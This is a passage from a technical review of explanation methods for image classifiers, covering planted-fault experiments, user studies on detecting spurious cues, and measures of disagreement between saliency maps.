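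In a 2020 student study, Bennett and Min attributed the mislabelling of cats as dogs to resemblance, and of ships as planes to distracting content. Their two ship pictures fitted the second idea. But when they compared the ratio of the true class's score to the wrong class's score over many errors, the two supposed causes had similar distributions. This doesn't refute their idea, since the ratio may be a poor measure, but the larger sample didn't support the distinction that the two pictures seemed to illustrate.

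Cleaning a sample can have a similar effect. For some of their tables, Hinns and Martens chose 100 pictures per class and discarded those with wrong labels, ambiguous content or a more prominent second object. This is sensible for describing how a network recognises a typical chihuahua, but it would remove many of the pictures that matter when investigating errors. Researchers can avoid both problems by sampling errors at random or fixing a selection rule before anyone looks at the maps, especially if they also include correctly classified pictures and report how many fit the pattern.

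### Patterns, candidate causes and rival readings

Even a frequent pattern can have several interpretations. In *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026) found that concept images for "tennis racket" were full of people. The network may have learned to use the player as a cue, or the image regions may include players only because they hold the rackets. The table lists common patterns with a likely cause and other interpretations that an engineer would need to rule out.

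| Pattern in the explanations | Candidate cause | Rival readings |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class bright on the background, true class bright on the object | Spurious background cue | The background contains an unlabelled object of the predicted class; a coarse map has spilled over the object's edge |
| Both classes bright on the same part of the object | Similar classes | The method or layer can't separate the classes; the network uses different features in the same place |
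| Little evidence for the true class anywhere | Missing cue, unfamiliar object or unusual view | Saturation hides the evidence; the object's colour matches the baseline |
| Different parts of the picture favour different classes | One part resembles the wrong class | The picture shows two objects; someone has tampered with the pixels |
| Many maps bright in the same corner | Tag, logo or hospital marker | The object often appears there; the method produces bright borders |
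| One named segment ranks high in many pictures | Reliance on that segment | The segment is small, which raises its average; it lowers the class score |
| Errors share a wrongly estimated concept | The network can't recognise that feature reliably | The concept labels are wrong; the estimate also reflects some other feature |
| Errors share correctly estimated concepts in a rare combination | Too few training examples of the combination | The real cause is missing from the concept list |
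| Concept images for one object also show another | The objects often appear together in training | The image regions are too large to separate objects that touch |
| The evidence for the predicted class looks sensible | Wrong or incomplete reference label | The map is plausible but unfaithful |
| No region or group stands out | Badly prepared input or damaged weights | The cue is spread over the whole picture, such as a tissue stain; the maps are too noisy |

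## How reliably do explanations reveal the cause of an error?

When a classifier mislabels an ordinary photograph, researchers don't know the cause for certain, so they can't check whether an explanation is correct. Instead, they plant a fault, for example by training a network to rely on a particular background or replacing some of its weights with random numbers, and test whether explanations reveal it. Planted faults are usually simpler and stronger than natural ones, so these experiments may overstate how well a method would work on a real error.

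### Backgrounds, labels, weights and unfamiliar inputs

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues planted four faults in convolutional networks and tested 15 attribution methods. To create a spurious cue, they put every bird in a training set against a sky background and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images could sort backgrounds with no animal in them into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the cue.

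One test compared the maps for 190 pictures with an ideal map that gives all the credit to the background and none to the animal. It used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, which suggests that their maps reflected the background.

The other two methods scored below 0.08. One squares the SmoothGrad scores, and the other, VarGrad, measures how much the gradients vary between noisy copies of the picture. Both probably produce a few very bright pixels on a dark map, which would not resemble an evenly bright background even if all of those pixels lay in the background. On a more lenient comparison, every method scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. But that comparison judged each method partly against its own map of the empty background, so a method could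 score well just by being consistent.

Wrong training labels were much harder to detect from the maps. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, then compared each mislabelled picture's maps from networks trained with the wrong and right labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, so a person would have little chance of noticing the bad label from the map. If both networks respond to the bird, similar maps make sense, because the label affects which class the bird supports, not where it is. Some of the similarity may also be faithful, because a network can classify a mislabelled bird correctly despite its label, and then an accurate map would not need to change.

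Ranking training pictures looked more promising in a small trial by Adebayo and colleagues. They ranked the pictures by self-influence, which estimates how much a training picture affects the network's loss on that same picture. Mislabelled pictures tend to score high because few others support their labels. For 50 examples, a person working down the ranking would have had to check 11% of the training set on average, versus about half in random order. The researchers caution that the method needs far more testing.

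To imitate damaged weights, researchers reset the layers of an ImageNet network one by one, starting at the top. Guided backpropagation and several related methods produced maps that were insensitive to the resets, while the maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP changed. Even a map that changes is of limited use for diagnosis, because an engineer with a damaged network would need a map from an intact copy to notice the difference. With an intact copy, comparing the two networks' outputs would be simpler.

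To test unfamiliar inputs, the researchers gave small pictures of clothing to networks trained on clothing, handwritten digits, birds and dogs, or ImageNet. The Integrated Gradients maps from the clothing and digit networks looked fairly similar (SSIM of 0.69), even though their pixel rankings were essentially uncorrelated (−0.003). Similarity between the ImageNet and clothing networks' maps varied more, from 0.12 to 0.87 depending on the method. A normal-looking map is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to recognize the kind of object in the image.

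### What 54 testers noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, then rated whether the classifier was ready for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

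Three of the faults made the predicted breeds visibly wrong: a reset top layer, dogs of breeds that were not in the training data, and training labels that were all random, compared with 10% in the other experiment. The testers rejected these classifiers, with median ratings of 1 or 2 for the random labels, and their reason was mostly the wrong breeds rather than the maps.

The remaining classifier had learned to recognise breeds by their backgrounds, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The test pictures had the same backgrounds, so its predictions would have looked fine. Testers still rated it much lower on average than a normal classifier, at 2.35 instead of 3.88 with plain gradients and 1.98 instead of 3.77 with SmoothGrad. With Integrated Gradients, however, they rated it slightly higher, at 3.05 compared with 2.81.

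The researchers conclude that people relied mainly on the predictions. This fits the three faults that made the predictions wrong, but the ratings for the background fault suggest that two of the three map types did raise doubts. Without a group that saw no maps, it is hard to tell how much of that doubt came from the strange backgrounds in the photographs themselves. The testers could also recognise a wrong breed, but they might not have spotted a wrong diagnosis on an X-ray, for example.

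### Cues that nobody has mentioned

Anyone judging the bird and dog maps knew that the background was the cue. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the harder case in which the investigator doesn't know what to look for. They used hand X-rays sorted by stage of development, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs. The planted cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue marked a single class. For example, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

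To confirm that a network relied on cue *c* for class *j*, they defined a spurious score:

$$SC_{c,j} = P\big(\hat y(x + c) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here ŷ(x) is the predicted class for a picture without the cue, and x + c is the same picture with the cue added. If a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to stages other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 180/200 = 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

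They then used SSIM for three comparisons:

- **Known cue:** the spurious network's map of a picture with the cue, compared with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Unknown cue:** the spurious and normal networks' maps of the same picture without the cue. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the investigator.
- **False alarm:** the two networks' maps of the same picture with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal network would appear to rely on the cue as well.

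The table gives the results for the tag, followed by those for the blur.

| Comparison | Pictures | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Hands | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.13 |
| Known cue | Knees | 0.51 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.18 | 0.47 / 0.17 | 0.76 / 0.31 |
| Known cue | Dogs | 0.71 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.79 / 0.31 | 0.88 / 0.35 |
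| Unknown cue | Hands | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.75 / 0.64 |
| Unknown cue | Knees | 0.32 / 0.23 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.67 |
| Unknown cue | Dogs | 0.42 / 0.38 | 0.41 / 0.33 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.71 |
| False alarm | Hands | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.68 / 0.51 |
| False alarm | Knees | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.45 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.58 |
| False alarm | Dogs | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.47 | 0.73 / 0.73 |

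The maps matched a known tag moderately to very well, and the researchers report similar results for the stripes. The maps matched a known blur poorly. However, an appendix table gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blurred hand X-rays in what appears to be the same comparison.

The researchers conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue. By their rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The values for guided backpropagation fit their conclusion, since its maps changed little when the network relied on a tag. But for the other three methods, the values for the tag are between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak similarity, so the spurious network's maps looked quite different from the normal network's even without a tag in the picture.

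Even so, the maps might not have alerted anyone. Two normal networks with different random starting weights might also produce maps with a similarity of only 0.4, in which case the difference wouldn't indicate a problem. The researchers don't report such a comparison. An investigator also usually has just one network, with no normal version to compare it to. The conclusion may well be right, but these numbers aren't enough to establish it.

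The evidence on false alarms is stronger. The researchers also compared the normal network's maps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that marks only the tag. For plain gradients on dog pictures, the similarity was 0.76 for the normal network and 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag. For Integrated Gradients, the figures were 0.77 and 0.79, in the same order. The gap was larger on hand X-rays, at 0.46 and 0.67 for Integrated Gradients. By this measure, a map that seems to point at a tag may be weak evidence that the network used it.

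Following one network as it learns a cue provides a better reference point. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) gradually trained a network to output a chosen class whenever a picture contained a small trigger pattern, saving copies along the way. For each copy, they recorded the probability of that class and the share of the trigger that fell within the top 10% of the explanation map. In one example, the correlation between the two was 0.979 for plain gradients and 0.607 for LIME, so the gradient maps closely tracked the network's growing reliance on the trigger. Calculating this correlation requires knowing where the trigger is.

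Adebayo and colleagues found a similar dependence on prior knowledge in other kinds of explanation. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but performed poorly on the blur even when it was supplied. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores for spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly. Another method, which proposes its own concepts by cutting pictures into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and blur.

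When the test picture contained a cue, influence functions ranked more training pictures with that cue among the most influential if the network relied on it. But they could also give false reassurance, because networks that relied on a cue did better than normal ones on a common check of whether the most influential training pictures belong to the same class as the test picture.

### Information that people may not see

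Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that such similarity values are hard to interpret. They used artificial heat maps to show that a useless explainer could get almost the same values as a nearly perfect one. For a network that relied on a stripe, the "ideal" explainer always marked the stripe or the place where it would normally be, except in pictures of the other class without a stripe. Another explainer produced random noise. The known-cue value was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise, and the unknown-cue values were 0.991 and 0.996.

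Their alternative, the Explainer Divergence Score, measures whether an explanation contains any information about a network's reliance on a cue, even if a person wouldn't notice it. They train a second classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. The score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from networks it hasn't seen, and guessing would score 0.5.

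The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier makes the best possible use of the explanations, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(E_{\text{spurious}},\, E_{\text{normal}})$$

where D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are. It is 0 if they follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. In practice, the classifiers were seldom accurate enough for the equation to hold, so the researchers report accuracy instead. The noise maps scored 0.512 and the ideal maps 0.823.

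For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The table lists the scores for flat shapes first, then those for three-dimensional shapes.

| Planted cue | Integrated Gradients | Influential training examples | Concept extraction |
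|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 0.799 / 1.00 | 0.887 / 0.675 | 0.715 / 0.595 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.831 / 0.996 | 0.881 / 0.867 | 0.707 / 0.720 |
| Noise over the whole picture | 0.717 / 0.987 | 0.795 / 0.703 | 0.744 / 0.569 |

All of these scores are above 0.5. More surprisingly, heat maps of three-dimensional shapes still gave scores of at least 0.984 when the picture contained no cue and belonged to a class that the cue had never marked. Cardozo and colleagues think people would see nothing suspicious in these maps, but they did not test this.

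The second classifier learned from the explanations of 140 networks, half of which relied on the cue in question. An investigator with a single suspicious network has no such collection and would need to know the cue to create one. The classifier may also have picked up side effects of training on altered pictures. The experiment shows that the information can be present in explanations, but people may still be unable to find it.

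*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses trained programs to decide which explanations are worth testing on people. A program receives the same information as a participant and learns to answer the same question, such as whether the training data contained a systematic error. When two explanations led to significantly different accuracy for the programs, people's accuracy differed in a similar way. But the programs have no human biases, so their high accuracy with an explanation doesn't guarantee that people will understand it.

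### Do explanations help people?

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, again on a scale from 1 to 5. They told some participants that the classifier might rely on spurious cues and left the others unaware. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Spurious classifier, not told | Spurious classifier, told |
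|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers stress that no group clearly rejected the spurious classifier unless it had both a warning and TCAV. Participants rated both classifiers 4 without a warning or an explanation, but rated the spurious one 3 with SmoothGrad or TCAV. These explanations seem to have made people less confident without giving them enough reason to reject the classifier. Seeing influential training pictures didn't help participants tell the two classifiers apart, and a warning alone left the spurious classifier rated higher than the normal one.

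*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 139 people could spot individual errors, which is a different task from deciding whether to trust a classifier in general. Participants saw a picture, its true label and one explanation, then judged whether the hidden prediction was correct. Half of the predictions were wrong. The survey dates from 2022 and used AlexNet and VGG16, which were already old networks.

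Participants were right most often, 69.8% of the time, when they saw only the network's confidence in its top three classes. They were right 60.3% of the time with Grad-CAM, 58.3% with LRP, 55.8% with SHAP, 54.5% with LIME and 53.2% with Integrated Gradients, compared with 50% for guessing. With Grad-CAM they accepted 78.4% of the correct predictions, but since half of all predictions were wrong, the overall figure implies that they caught only about 42% of the errors. With SHAP they caught 78.1% of the errors but accepted only 33.5% of the correct predictions. The SHAP maps apparently made people suspicious of most predictions, whether right or wrong.

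One possible reason for such weak results is that the maps were unfaithful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by varying the correctness of the explanations. 200 people saw curves that a simulated classifier had assigned to one of two classes, depending on whether a short section contained an added peak or valley. A heat map highlighted part of each curve. Depending on the participant's group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the section that decided the class. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's output for 20 more curves.

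| Overlap with the decisive section | Correct predictions | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70% overlap, participants did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and reducing the overlap to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Perfect maps helped some people much more than others. Of the people who had them, 23 got at least 80% of the answers right, while many others stayed near 50%.

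Cause and effect are clearer in this experiment than in studies that compare existing methods, because its maps differed only in the location of the highlight. It used curves so that people couldn't rely on what they know about objects, which means the numbers don't apply directly to photographs. The simulated classifier never made a mistake. Because no group worked without a map, it is unclear whether the inaccurate maps merely failed to help or drew attention to the wrong place.

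For photographs, the usefulness of heat maps depends on the dataset. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Colin and others in which people learned from heat maps to predict a classifier's outputs on several sets of images. More faithful methods did not consistently lead to better predictions, and for some datasets they were associated with worse ones. Fel similarly concludes that heat maps are good enough to identify biases in simple settings but of little use in complex ones. He considers two possible reasons. Networks may use strategies that people find unnatural, or maps may leave out too much because they show only where the evidence is. If the second is right, a map is most useful when the highlighted region contains just one plausible cue, such as a tag in an empty corner.

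How well people think they understand an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them. In the experiment with the curves, 59% of participants with perfect maps said they understood how the classifier worked, as did 40% of those whose maps had 70% overlap, where predictions were close to guessing. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had a current language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write short texts to accompany heat maps and other visual explanations. Among 128 participants, the texts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The study did not measure whether participants became better at finding errors, and they could become worse if a text makes an unfaithful map more convincing.

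### What an investigator must already suspect

Adebayo and colleagues say that a heat map can confirm reliance on a visible cue only if the picture contains the cue and the map explains the class associated with it. An engineer inspecting a network before any errors have occurred may not meet these conditions. For example, if 2% of the pictures have a tag, a random sample of 30 has only a 45% chance of including a tagged picture.

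Someone investigating an error may be in a better position. If a tag caused a network to label an adult's hand "pre-puberty", the misclassified picture contains the tag, and the predicted class is the one the tag goes with. Both conditions hold even if nobody suspected the tag. This is an inference, because the 2022 study did not look at errors separately. It also doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. The investigator would still have to recognise the tag as a possible cause and check that the network used it, for example by removing the tag and rerunning the classifier.

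If a missing cue causes the error, as with Bacha and George's sheep without a red square, the investigator has to think of looking at the training data but doesn't have to suspect that particular cue. Wrong training labels also require checking the training data, since they hardly affected the maps in the 2020 experiments.

To find a cue that is spread across the picture, such as blur, an investigator must already suspect that specific cue, and even then a heat map or TCAV may not confirm it. With methods that work from a list of named features, such as Hinns and Martens's tables, the investigator must suspect even visible cues in advance.

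When damaged weights or an unfamiliar input causes an error, there is no cue to find. In the experiments described here, a single map did not reliably reveal either cause, and people noticed these faults because the predictions were obviously wrong. When the wrong class is plausible, an investigator has to test for both causes regardless of what the map shows. Comparing the network with an intact copy can reveal damaged weights, and checking the training data for similar images can show whether the input was unfamiliar.

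## How often do explanations of the same image disagree?

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers recruited mainly through explainability groups and mailing lists, so the participants probably compare explanations more than most engineers do.

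Published figures for explanations of the same image range from nearly perfect agreement to no agreement. Much of this variation depends on what the researchers compared and how they measured agreement.

### Six measures of disagreement

Of the 25 interviewees, 24 said that raw scores from different methods aren't directly comparable. For example, a LIME score is a coefficient in a linear fit, while a SHAP score is a share of the output. Interviewees looked instead at which features ranked highest (21 people), whether each feature counted for or against the prediction (19), the order of the top features (18), and the relative order of features they cared about (16).

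Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Four of them compare the *k* features with the largest scores, ignoring the sign when choosing them. The simplest is feature agreement:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}$$

where T_A and T_B are the sets of top features according to methods A and B. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if it has both.

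The other two measures use any set of features that the user selects, which may be all of them. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient:

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of features and d_i is the difference between the two ranks of feature *i*. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

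Suppose a picture has seven regions. Method A ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, and method B ranks them 1, 3, 2, 6, 7, 4, 5. The methods give region 2 opposite signs and agree on the sign of every other region. With *k* = 5, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | What counts as agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Regions 1, 2 and 3 are in both top fives | 0.6 |
| Sign agreement | Regions 1 and 3 also have the same sign | 0.4 |
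| Rank agreement | Only region 1 has the same position | 0.2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Only region 1 has the same position and sign | 0.2 |
| Rank correlation | Ranks of all seven regions | 0.68 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 16 of 21 pairs are in the same order | 0.76 |

Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or another measure is below 0.75. By that rule, these two explanations disagree on the first four measures and agree on the last two.

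Rank agreement is strict, since region 2 gets no credit for being second in one list and third in the other. The journal version of the study, published in 2024, adds a less strict measure, in which each shared region starts at 1 and loses the difference between its two ranks divided by *k*. Regions 1, 2 and 3 then count as 1, 0.8 and 0.8, which gives 2.6/5, or 0.52.

The values also depend on the number of features. Any two top-five lists drawn from seven regions must share at least three regions, so a feature agreement of 0.6 is the lowest possible here, and random choices would average 0.71. With 100 superpixels, random choices would average 0.05, and 0.6 would be strong agreement.

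### Superpixels and pixels

Krishna and colleagues explained the predictions of a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on 1,449 PASCAL VOC photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP scored superpixels taken from the dataset's object outlines and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The other five measures of agreement ranged from 0.82 for signed rank agreement to 0.95 for feature agreement.

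The gradient methods scored individual pixels, and their scores showed almost no agreement. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and other pairs of gradient methods had similarly low correlations.

Part of this contrast comes from whether explanations are compared by pixel or by region. In a picture with four pixels, two on a feeder and two on foliage, one method might give the feeder pixels scores of 10 and 1 while another gives them 1 and 10, and both might give the foliage pixels 3 and 2. The rank correlation across the four pixels is −0.8, but the methods agree perfectly on the two regions because both give the feeder a total of 11 and the foliage a total of 5.

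Real pictures have tens of thousands of pixels, and rank correlation gives each pixel the same weight. The order of the many pixels with scores near zero is mostly noise, and it can outweigh the order of the few that matter. A correlation of 0.001 therefore doesn't show that Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad highlighted different objects.

Large superpixels have the opposite effect. If a picture is split into just one object and its background, two methods that both score the object higher will produce identical rankings. They may still differ about which part of the object mattered, but one score per superpixel can't show this. A superpixel that contained both the feeder and the bees would hide the conflict that someone investigating the "hummingbird" error needs to see.

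The two figures also come from different pairs of methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the unit. LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related, so they can be expected to agree. A cleaner test would average the Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scores within the same outlines and then correlate the results. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey write that the study shows median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable, but they leave out the 0.90 for superpixels.

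### Overlap between highlighted regions

In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad (2025) compared only the brightest regions of two maps for a ResNet-50, which avoids ranking every pixel. They measured intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. On PASCAL VOC, the overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4, and they report similarly low values for other pairs, involving SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Score-CAM.

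An overlap of 0.4 is a smaller disagreement than it sounds. If the two regions are the same size, each shares 57% of its area with the other. If one method highlights a whole bird and the other only its head, which makes up 30% of the bird, the overlap is 0.3 even though the smaller region is entirely inside the larger one. Grad-CAM's enlarged grid and LIME's superpixels also have differently shaped borders, so their regions can't match perfectly.

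Some of the disagreement seems to concern the background. Somani and Prasad compared the maps with object outlines and found an average overlap of 0.70 for Grad-CAM and 0.46 for LIME on PASCAL VOC. In many cases, at least 30% of the area that LIME or SHAP highlighted lay outside the object, according to outlines from a segmentation model. For someone investigating an error, disagreement about the background is more serious than disagreement about how much of the bird to highlight.

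The researchers also combined several maps into one, giving more weight to maps that are concentrated and overlap with the others. The table shows how well the combined map overlaps with object outlines, compared with Grad-CAM++, the best single method on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Fused map | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| PASCAL VOC (everyday objects) | 0.78 | 0.71 |
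| USIS10K (underwater scenes) | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Somani and Prasad want maps that help a program outline objects, so they count high overlap as a success. High overlap doesn't show that a map is faithful, because the classifier may have relied on the background. The fused map also did much worse than Grad-CAM++ on the underwater pictures, so combining maps didn't reliably help even with outlining.

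### Mammograms and blood cells

The figures are lower for medical images. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan (2022) explained a small convolutional network that classifies mammograms as benign or malignant. For each of 56 test images, they counted the pixels in LIME's six most important segments, took the same number of top pixels from RISE and SHAP, and measured the share of pixels in common.

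| Methods | Average overlap | Range |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and RISE | 28.3% | 7.7–52.2% |
| LIME and SHAP | 24.7% | 8.7–48.2% |
| RISE and SHAP | 22.5% | 0–45.0% |
| All three | 9.5% | 0–25.9% |

How poor an overlap of 28% is depends on how much of the image the six segments covered. If they covered 10%, random selections would share 10% of their pixels, so 28% would be well above chance, but it would be barely above chance if they covered 25%. The researchers chose six segments partly because agreement among all three methods first fell at seven, so this setting may slightly overstate how much the methods agree.

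The study also compared the order of the pixels using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pixel pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Over all pixels, tau was 0.154 for LIME and SHAP but only 0.004 for LIME and RISE, even though LIME and RISE had the largest overlap. This reversal probably has more to do with the scores than with the network. In this study, LIME marked each pixel only as in or out of the top segments, and SHAP gave every pixel in a segment the same score, so most comparisons between pixels were ties. This makes tau hard to interpret.

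Two radiologists then scored the plausibility of the explanations of ten images, from 0 for complete disagreement with their own opinion to 3 for complete agreement. Neither gave a 3. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that RISE did best, but this holds only for the first radiologist, whose scores averaged 1.1 for RISE, 0.6 for SHAP and 0.4 for LIME. The second radiologist scored SHAP highest, with an average of 0.7, compared with 0.4 for both RISE and LIME.

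In this study, all three methods tended to highlight the background on the same images, usually ones with an unusual breast shape. The researchers attribute this to faults in the explanations, because the network was 96.4% accurate. But a network can be accurate while using the background, and the agreement between methods may be a sign that this one did. The methods may also share a fault, since all three work by hiding parts of the image.

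More recent work shows where maps differ within an image. Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied networks that detect malaria parasites in pictures of single blood cells. They compared Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, and Integrated Gradients with GradientSHAP. After scaling each map to run from 0 to 1, they marked a pixel *p* as a disagreement if

$$|A_p - B_p| > \mu + \sigma$$

where A_p and B_p are the two scores, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the differences across the picture. A separate agreement map marks the pixels that score more than one standard deviation above the mean in both maps.

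Grad-CAM and Score-CAM differed in large, connected areas. In an EfficientNet-B0, they agreed on the centre of the parasite and disagreed near its outer edge. In a ResNet-18, they disagreed inside the parasite and partly agreed on a dot of chromatin, which helps experts identify the parasite's stage. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP differed in scattered specks, which are much harder to interpret.

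These maps show where two explanations differ most, but not by how much, because the threshold is set separately for each picture. If two explanations were nearly identical, with an average difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the program would still mark every pixel where they differed by more than 0.03. Kanamugire and Djoumessi describe the patterns but don't give an overall rate of disagreement.

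### What practitioners do about it

After the interviews, Krishna and colleagues ran a survey to find out how people deal with conflicting explanations. It also had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Twelve of them had taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a network that predicts a criminal defendant's risk rating under COMPAS, a commercial tool that judges use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The network used seven facts about the defendant, such as age and number of earlier crimes, so the survey involved no images. The researchers also told participants to assume the prediction was correct, so nobody was looking for the cause of an error.

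The researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly by their measures, but 32% of the responses described the two explanations as mostly or completely in agreement. At least for short lists of features, the measures seem to indicate more disagreement than people see.

When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one of the explanations or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

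None of these reasons involves checking what the network used. Going by intuition is especially risky for errors, because it selects for plausibility.

The survey also asked how people handle disagreements in their own work. Only 14 participants said they had met any. Seven of them used arbitrary personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the easiest one to implement. Five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's often-quoted figure of 86% combines the first two groups, so it is a share of these 14 people, not of everyone surveyed. With so few people, the true share of similar practitioners who rely on arbitrary rules could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 77%.

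### Differences in detail and differences in cause

None of these studies reports how often two explanations suggest different causes for an error, which is the kind of disagreement that matters most to an investigator. The mammogram study had few errors to examine, since its network misclassified only two of its 56 test images.

For the picture of bees on a feeder that a classifier labelled "hummingbird", Integrated Gradients might highlight dots along the feeder's rim, while Grad-CAM highlights a patch over the whole feeder. The maps look different, but both suggest that the classifier relied on the feeder, a spurious cue. If LIME highlighted the bees instead, the suspected cause would be the resemblance between bees and hummingbirds as small flying animals. The remedy for relying on the feeder would be to add training pictures of feeders without birds, while the remedy for confusing the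 animals would be to add more varied pictures of bees.

The standard measures can miss this distinction by overstating or understating disagreement. If a feeder consists of ten superpixels and two methods each rank a different five highest, feature agreement is 0, even though both methods highlight the feeder. On a chest X-ray, two methods might share four of their top five regions, all in the lungs, while the fifth is a hospital marker for one method and a shoulder for the other. Feature agreement is then 0.8, which passes the threshold for trivial disagreement, but only one explanation gives a reason to suspect the marker.

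Comparing scores for the candidate causes is more informative. This is close to what the interviewees did when they checked the relative order of features they cared about. Suppose one method gives the feeder 5, the bees 2 and the foliage 1, while another gives them 2, 6 and 1. Two of the three pairs are in the same order, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.67. That average matters less than which pair changed order, because here the change determines whether the feeder or the bees are the main suspected cause. However, the comparison leaves out any cue that nobody has listed.

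Opposite signs can also suggest different causes, but only if the scores are large. Scores of 0.01 and −0.01 for the foliage both mean that it hardly mattered, whereas scores of 4 and −4 for the feeder would conflict over whether it caused the error or worked against it. Grad-CAM maps and maps of absolute gradients have no negative values, so comparing their signs with another map's is meaningless.

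Some apparent conflicts disappear once the investigator checks what each map explains. Sarpong and Commey recommend first confirming that both methods explain the same output and use the same unit. For example, the bees' wings could be bright in a map of the "hummingbird" score and dark in a map of how far that score exceeds the "bee" score, and both maps would be correct.

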